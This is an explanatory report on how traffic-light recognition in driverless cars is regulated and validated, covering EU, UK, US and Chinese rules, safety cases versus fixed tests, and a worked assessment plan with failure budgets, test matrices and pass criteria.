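The traffic light tests have no comparable figures. They take place on real roads and include going straight, turning left and turning right. Testers must run each manoeuvre with no vehicle ahead, behind a car, and behind a motorcycle or similar vehicle, which makes nine combinations. The regulation sets no number of repetitions, recognition distance, lamp brightness or sun position. If the authority ran each combination once and the car obeyed every light, its true violation rate could still be as high as 28%.

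The authority therefore also examines the manufacturer's safety case. The manufacturer has to show that the car doesn't increase risk compared with manual driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. The scenario requirement matters because a fleet's average can hide poor performance in conditions such as low sun. Authorities can accept simulation as evidence if the manufacturer shows that it matches physical tests, but simulation can't replace the required physical tests. Assessors need expertise in ISO 26262 and the predecessor of ISO 21448, which gives these voluntary standards some legal weight.

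A footnote gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion for market introduction. Manufacturers may use another metric if they can justify it. Showing with 95% confidence that a fleet meets this criterion would take 30 million hours of operation without a death. A fleet that drives two million miles a week at an average of 20 mph would need almost six years to reach that total.

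Turning the figure into a limit for traffic lights takes several more assumptions. Suppose the manufacturer allows misread red lights to cause 1% of the permitted deaths, one red-light violation in 1,000 is fatal, and the car meets 20 red lights an hour. The limit is then

0.01 × 10⁻⁷ × 1,000 / 20 = 5 × 10⁻⁸

or one violation in 20 million red lights. If one violation in 100 is fatal, the limit becomes one in 200 million. Two careful manufacturers could easily differ by a factor of ten.

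Cars must record events such as collisions, emergency manoeuvres and system failures, together with the software version. The version number would help later testers check whether they have the same system. But running a red light is not a listed event, so a car that runs one without colliding or making an emergency manoeuvre need not record it on board.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the rules in March 2026. Until then, a manufacturer could register no more than 1,500 driverless vehicles of one type a year in the EU under a small-series scheme. The European Commission is lifting this limit, starting with valet parking. The amendment adds separate valet parking tests at speeds of up to 30 km/h.

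In those tests, the approval authority sets the pass/fail criteria, but the manufacturer specifies the "smallest relevant object", meaning the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect and react to. Testers put this object in the car's path on ramps, behind curves and in parking spaces. If the manufacturer chose an object the size of a five-year-old, a car could pass every basic test without anyone checking whether it detects a toddler. That would be checked only if the authority noticed the gap and required additional tests.

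### The United Kingdom, the United States and China

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024. To count as self-driving under the Act, a car must be able to travel safely and legally without a human monitoring it. "Legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction, so running a red light is relevant even if it doesn't cause a crash. The Act requires a statement of safety principles that aims for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, but it doesn't set a maximum number of infractions. The government planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

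US manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards. When Sidley reviewed the rules in March 2026, no federal standard covered automated driving as a whole. Federal law requires vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective, and a measured braking test fits that requirement much better than a judgement about whether a safety case is convincing. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not turn the UN text into national regulation, though the text may still influence what US regulators expect. A bill before Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act, would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles.

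NHTSA can still investigate defects and require recalls. Since 2021, it has also required companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving or driver assistance. The Dallas car ran a red light without hitting anyone, so the company would not have had to report it. The EU's on-board records have the same gap.

The AAMVA (2026), an association of North American driver licensing and vehicle registration officials, proposes an international database that would include traffic violations, near misses and software changes. If it also recorded how many traffic lights the cars had encountered, authorities could calculate violation rates.

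China has both mandatory and voluntary national standards. A voluntary 2022 standard on track tests for automated driving includes traffic light scenarios. In September 2025, the government published a draft mandatory standard for Level 2 driver assistance. At the UN talks in January 2026, China's representative described a national regulation for automated driving that builds on the UN draft but adds more detailed provisions. China's regulation may therefore be closer to fixed requirements than the UN text is, while keeping the safety case.

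### Safety cases or fixed tests

Supporters of safety cases can argue that automated vehicles differ too much for a single list of tests. A shuttle that follows one bus lane may never encounter a right-turn arrow, while a robotaxi may encounter hundreds a day. The same list would be partly irrelevant to the shuttle and incomplete for the robotaxi. A developer also knows weaknesses of its system that an outside tester might not think to look for.

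Track tests can't establish very low failure rates either, so a developer has to combine track results with simulation, recorded data and road experience. The developer can use a safety case to explain how these sources of evidence fit together.

A safety case can contain claims that no evidence could refute. Suppose a company claims that its car "reliably recognises traffic lights within its operational design domain". If the car runs a red light, the company can reply that one error doesn't make it unreliable, or that the lamp was too dim to fall within the domain. A claim that the car runs fewer than one red light in a million, with a stated minimum lamp brightness, would be much easier to check. The measurements in UL 4600 partly solve this problem, but the developer still chooses the threshold.

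Outsiders also can't check a safety argument that isn't public. Under the EU regulation, the manufacturer keeps its confidential hazard analysis and lets the authority inspect it, while the authority's own review consists of spot checks. AAMVA supports safety cases but wants independent reviews, public summaries and regular updates based on operating data. It also urges NHTSA to clarify minimum standards for testing. A public summary would help most if it included the failure rates claimed for each condition, since a general description of the company's process would give readers little to test.

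Fixed public tests make it easier to compare cars and to detect frequent failures. If low sun makes a car misread a red light half the time, five runs have a 97% chance of showing the error at least once. Fixed tests also prevent the company from arguing afterwards that it defined success differently. The independent night tests of emergency braking found serious weaknesses in cars on sale, although the testers could not inspect the software.

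The main objection is that developers may design for the test. Random selection, as in Euro NCAP's tests, would make this harder. Suppose the authority publishes the 150 combinations of lamp, weather and light from the earlier example and draws ten of them at random on the day of the test. Developers would have to prepare for all 150, and a car that always fails in 15 of them would be caught 66% of the time. But a car that fails in only one would be caught just 7% of the time, so random selection is much better at exposing broad weaknesses than isolated ones.

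Safety cases and fixed tests can be used together, and the EU already requires both. Its rules for cut-ins set a precise limit on behaviour without prescribing sensors or software. A similar rule for traffic lights could specify how far from the stop line a car must respond to a red light, across a published range of lamp brightness and sun positions. The safety case would still have to cover rarer failures and conditions outside that range.

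Such a rule could still be added to the UN texts. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, describes them as the start of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafting group has requested a second phase of work, with final proposals for amendments due by January 2029.

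## A worked assessment plan for traffic light recognition

Suppose a company wants to run 100 robotaxis in Karlsruhe without safety drivers, using a pipeline like the one in ATLAS. The cars would drive on streets with speed limits of up to 50 km/h, at all hours, in dry weather, rain, fog and light snow. The fleet size, tolerable rate, budget shares, test conditions, run times and pass marks in this plan are illustrative, and a real assessor would replace them with local data.

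### From a tolerable rate to a failure budget

The plan starts from the event that matters, a car entering a junction on red. Say the city tolerates one such entry per 50,000 hours of driving. If a car meets 20 red lights an hour, the tolerable probability per red-light approach is

1 / (50,000 × 20) = 10⁻⁶

or one in a million. If each car drives 10 hours a day, the fleet would run a red light about once every 50 days. The assessor then divides this budget among the parts of the pipeline:

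| Part | Failures allowed per million red-light approaches | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and filter | 0.4 | A reflection fills the buffer with green readings |
| Association | 0.2 | The system matches a green arrow to the position of a red lamp |
| Map | 0.1 | The map assigns the wrong signal group to the lane |
| Planning | 0.2 | The car drives off although it has read red correctly |
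| Reserve | 0.1 | A cause that nobody assigned to a part |

If every red-light entry comes from a failure listed in one of these rows, the total probability of entering on red can't exceed the sum of the shares, even if the parts tend to fail together.

This plan gives detection, association and the map 70% of the budget. Gottschalk and colleagues assumed that perception should get between a tenth and a half of the total acceptable risk, but they were considering all fatal accidents, and stopping at a line is fairly simple for a planner that knows the light is red. Still, the planner can fail on any approach, including the vast majority on which perception is right. This is why failures of the driving policy dominated the results in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025). That finding depends on the chosen parameters, but it is a good reason to test whether the planner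 stays within its share instead of assuming that it will.

### Where shared causes break the division

Some failures, such as the wrong match in the hidden-lamp example, cannot be traced to a single part, so the assessor also has to test the parts together.

A bigger problem arises when engineers multiply the error probabilities of redundant components. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) gives the example of a car with a camera, a lidar and a radar that brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. If their errors are independent, the estimated probability that the car fails to brake is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. If testers recorded only whether the car braked, they would need about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate.

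Traffic lights offer no such variety of sensors. Suppose two cameras each misread a red light on one approach in 1,000, and all these errors occur in low sun, which affects 1% of approaches. Each camera then fails on 10% of low-sun approaches. Even if the cameras fail independently of each other in low sun, both fail with a probability of

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴

Multiplying the two average rates would give 10⁻⁶, which is 100 times too low. The true figure is 250 times the share for detection. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes a beta-binomial model for dependent sensor errors, in which the probability of failure itself varies, but someone still has to measure how much.

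Confidence scores may not help much either. In experiments on small images by Gottschalk and colleagues, the correlation between two networks' failures was close to 1 on the images where the networks' certainty was highest, and 0.23 to 0.45 where it was lowest. A filter that gives more weight to confident readings, like the one in ATLAS, offers little protection against errors that both networks make with high confidence.

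### Splitting the budget by condition

One remedy is to estimate the failure rate separately for each condition and weight it by how often the condition occurs. *The missing link* works through an example with a lidar detector and a car that has to stop behind another one. The approach lasts at most 55 frames, and the calculation treats 14 or more misses as a crash:

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
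|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper bound on the miss rate (99% interval) | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Probability of at least 14 misses at that bound | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Upper bound on the share of scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |
| Contribution to the total | 1.12 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.86 × 10⁻⁵ |

Crowded scenes make up 89% of the total, although the detector missed slightly fewer cars in them. There were only 67 crowded frames, so the true miss rate could be much higher than the measured one. With 1,479 crowded frames and the same detector and measured miss rate, the total would have been almost 90% lower.

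The calculation assumes that misses are independent from frame to frame, which is wrong for unusual-looking cars, according to the paper itself. If the detector failed in every frame for one car in 1,000, those cars alone would give a probability of 10⁻³, ten times the calculated total.

Suppose low sun affects 2% of red-light approaches in Karlsruhe and gets a quarter of the detection share, or 10⁻⁷ per red-light approach. The pipeline may then misread at most one in 200,000 approaches in low sun and one in about 3.3 million in other conditions.

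### The test matrix

The assessor turns the operational design domain into a list of factors, each with a few levels:

| Factor | Levels | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Overcast day, low sun behind the signal, dusk, night | 4 |
| Weather | Dry, rain, fog, snow | 4 |
| Distance at which the signal comes into view | Over 100 m, 50–100 m, under 50 m | 3 |
| Signal type | Plain circle, single arrow, combined arrow, on-demand signal, temporary signal at roadworks | 5 |
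| Occlusion | None, branch across the lamp, lorry in front for two seconds | 3 |
| Sensor fault | None, dirty lens, misaligned camera, frozen image | 4 |
| Signal operation | Normal, dark, flashing yellow | 3 |

This gives 4 × 4 × 3 × 5 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 8,640 combinations. The assessor would remove the few that make little sense, such as low sun in dense fog.

The meaning of one factor can depend on another. On-demand signals, which Polley and colleagues describe as common in Germany, have two lamps, neither of them green, and are dark when not in use. A dark signal with three lamps has therefore probably lost power, but a dark on-demand signal may be working normally.

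Pairwise selection picks a short list of scenarios in which every level of each factor appears at least once with every level of every other factor. The matrix has 288 such pairs of levels from different factors. The list needs at least 5 × 4 = 20 scenarios, because each signal type has to appear with each kind of light. In practice it may be slightly longer, say 25.

Those 25 scenarios can miss failures that occur only when three conditions combine. The matrix has 1,762 three-way combinations and each scenario contains 35, so the 25 scenarios cover at most 875, just under half. A specific combination, such as low sun, a temporary signal and a dirty lens, has about a 30% chance of being included.

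The assessor should also check that the list covers all pairs. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) used this method in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* for SMIRK, an open-source emergency braking system that they built to demonstrate a safety case in a simulator. They reduced 2,430 combinations to 25 scenarios and reported full pairwise coverage. But the factors include six kinds of pedestrian and five walking directions, so full coverage needs at least 30 scenarios. In the published list, only one of the six kinds of pedestrian walks straight towards the car.

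Pairwise selection matters most on a track. If a track run takes five minutes, running all 8,640 combinations once would take 720 hours, while running 25 scenarios would take about two. In simulation, at 30 seconds a run, all the combinations take 72 hours on one computer. The assessor can run every combination at least once in simulation and use the 25 selected scenarios for repeated runs and track tests.

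### Where to run each test

| What the test varies | Main method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weather, darkness and signal type | Real labelled images | Artificial rain and darkness may not resemble the real thing |
| Distance, occlusion and the timing of colour changes | Closed-loop simulation | The result depends on when the car brakes, and repeats are cheap |
| Sensor faults | Altered recordings, then track runs with the real fault | Software can repeat a fault exactly, but may imitate it badly |
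| Dark, flashing and temporary signals | Track with a mobile signal, simulation with other traffic | These are rare on the road and dangerous to stage there |
| Low sun | Recordings at selected junctions and times of day | Real glare is hard to simulate and hard to schedule on a track |
| Map errors | Recordings replayed with a deliberately altered map | Nobody has to wait for a junction to change |
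| Overall rate of red-light entries | Public roads with safety drivers | Only real traffic has the natural mix of conditions |

The fleet would meet 20,000 red lights a day on the road. By the 3/n rule, it would need three million approaches without a failure to support the overall limit, which would take 150 days. To support detection's share of that limit alone, it would need 7.5 million, which would take just over a year. If a safety driver brakes for a red light, the assessor counts a failure unless a replay shows that the car would have stopped.

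Labelling so much data by hand is unrealistic. Gottschalk and colleagues estimated that directly proving perception to be safer than a human's, measured by deaths, would require at least 1.5 trillion labelled frames and cost at least €1.16 trillion. Junctions that broadcast their signal state by radio could supply some of the labels for traffic lights, as long as the pipeline ignores these messages during the test.

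### Pass criteria

Czarnecki and Salay (2019), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, argue that perception requirements should state the detection range, uncertainty and timing for each scenario, based on the risk of a crash. For traffic lights at 50 km/h, the criteria could be:

| Output | Counts as a failure if | Highest acceptable rate | Trials needed without a failure |
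|---|---|---|---|
| Red read as green | It happens within 35 m of the stop line, or while the car is waiting there | 1 in 1.4 million red-light approaches | 4.3 million |
| Green read as red | The car stops or brakes harder than 2 m/s² | 1 in 1,000 green-light approaches | 3,000 |
| Unknown | It lasts over 1 second within 100 m of a working, visible signal | 1 in 200 approaches | 600 |
| Delay | The pipeline takes over 0.4 seconds to register a change to yellow or red | 1 in 1,000 changes | 3,000 |

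The 35 metres consist of 32 metres of braking at 3 m/s² and the 2.6 metres the car travels during ATLAS's average reaction time. In rain, the assessor would use 50 metres, because a car on a wet road may need 42 metres to stop. The criterion includes waiting cars because some of the Tesla crashes under investigation involved cars that stopped at a red light and then drove on.

The length of the yellow phase limits the delay. A car that is 41.7 metres from the line when a three-second yellow begins would reach the line just as the light turns red. Braking at 3 m/s² takes 32.2 metres, which leaves 9.5 metres, or 0.69 seconds, for everything that happens before full braking. If the planner and brakes need 0.25 seconds, a little over 0.4 seconds remain for perception. ATLAS's worst case of 0.381 seconds would just pass. A stricter limit is possible, since Polley and colleagues cited an estimate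 in 2024 that safe braking in adverse conditions requires a latency of at most 0.1 seconds. ATLAS meets that limit if only processing is counted (0.081 seconds), but not if the filter is included (0.184 seconds).

If the camera delivers a frozen image, any colour the pipeline reports is a guess, so the assessor should require it to report "unknown" and check that the car stops. If the signal is dark, the pipeline should report "off", and the assessor should check that the car follows the rule for a dark signal of that type.

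The criteria also have to cover what the car does. SMIRK's system tests required only that the car start braking when a pedestrian was in its path. The car met this criterion in all 25 scenarios, including two in which it hit the pedestrian. In one of those two, the only scenario with a pedestrian heading straight towards the car, the car started at 16 m/s and was still moving at 15.99 m/s when it hit her.

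Suppose the assessor wants to show that the car fails in fewer than 1% of simulated runs in each of the 25 scenarios on the short list. For a single scenario, 95% confidence requires 299 runs without a failure. But testing 25 scenarios gives a bad one more chances to pass by luck. To keep the total risk of this at 5%, the assessor can allow each scenario a risk of only 5% / 25 = 0.2%, which requires 619 runs without a failure. All 25 scenarios then need 15,475 runs, or 129 hours on one computer.

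### What would make the results credible

The test data must be separate from the development data. Polley and colleagues (2024) evaluated detectors on two public datasets. Most reached an mAP of up to 0.95 on the validation images, which developers use to compare versions during training, but no more than about 0.65 on images kept out of development. In Karlsruhe, the assessor should reserve whole junctions for testing, because another image of a junction used in development adds little that is new.

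SMIRK illustrates what separate data can reveal. Its "safety cage" is a second network that rejects images unlike the training data, so that the car doesn't brake for objects such as traffic cones. The cage raised the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 173 to 193 on the developers' own test images, but from 165 to 2,927 on images reserved for the final check. Over 90% of the additional misses involved a single figure, a construction worker absent from both networks' training data.

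The assessor needs results for each condition as well as the average. SMIRK was allowed to miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, and it missed 3.2% overall. But the published counts imply that it missed the construction worker in over 8% of images at that range. It also missed 22% of the pedestrians cut off by the edge of the image. Borg and colleagues list the weakness at the image edge in their log of known errors, but they examined only children in more detail, as the most difficult group.

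The company should publish the criteria and the number of runs before testing starts. One of SMIRK's requirements is that in 99% of five-image sequences, the system misses a pedestrian at most once. That allows 1% of sequences to fail, but the results table uses a limit of 3%. The measured figure was 2.3%, so the system meets the limit in the table but not the one in the requirement. This may be a simple mistake, but a reader can't tell which limit was set first.

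Every rate needs a confidence interval, as the 67 crowded frames show. The assessor also has to choose the confidence level in advance, since moving from 95% to 99% raises the number of failure-free trials required by about half. Simulated results should count only if the simulator reproduces the recognition distances and misreadings measured on the track.

Independent reviewers should run tests as well as read reports. Engineers from a separate company, Infotiv, led the final check of SMIRK's detector and had not helped develop it. But they were partners in the same project, so an assessor chosen by the city would be more independent.

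Finally, the company has to retest after every change:

- **New or moved cameras:** repeat the whole plan, because every image changes.
- **New software:** repeat all simulations and a random selection of track tests, even if the change seems unrelated. The change that made Waymo's cars pass school buses was in prediction.
- **New map:** replay recordings from every junction that changed, and check which signal group the car follows on each route.

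If the company releases new software every seven weeks, the fleet meets only 980,000 red lights with each version. If no failures occur, this supports an upper limit on the failure rate of about three per million red lights, so a claim of one per million would also need evidence from earlier versions.

### How published safety cases compare

None of these three published examples covers traffic lights, but each contains parts of such a plan:

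| | SMIRK | *The missing link* | BMW's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Hitting a pedestrian, or braking for no reason | Hitting a stopped car | All hazards of the system |
| Conditions | Simulated country road in clear daylight, at most one pedestrian | Summer daytime data based on Karlsruhe | Motorway traffic jams, up to 60 km/h |
| Link between crash risk and component errors | None in numbers | Calculated for one hazard | Estimated by simulation |
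| Published evidence | Code, data and test results | One worked example | Method, with simplified numbers |

SMIRK's safety case is the most completely documented of the three, with 34 pieces of evidence. But Borg and colleagues adapted most of its performance limits from earlier work and did not derive them from a tolerable crash rate. SMIRK could therefore meet every limit without anyone knowing how often it would hit a pedestrian. *The missing link* provides the calculation that SMIRK lacks, but leaves the risk from all other hazards as an unknown term.

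Werling and colleagues describe the framework behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which went through regulatory approval. They argue that ISO 21448 calls for breaking down a vehicle's risk target into component requirements but is vague about how, and they use simulation and sensitivity analysis to do it. Their method is the closest to the budget in this plan. But they chose their examples for clarity and warn that the numbers may be unrealistic, so outsiders can't check whether the system met its target. With SMIRK, anyone can recalculate the results from the published counts, and doing so reveals the problem with the construction worker.
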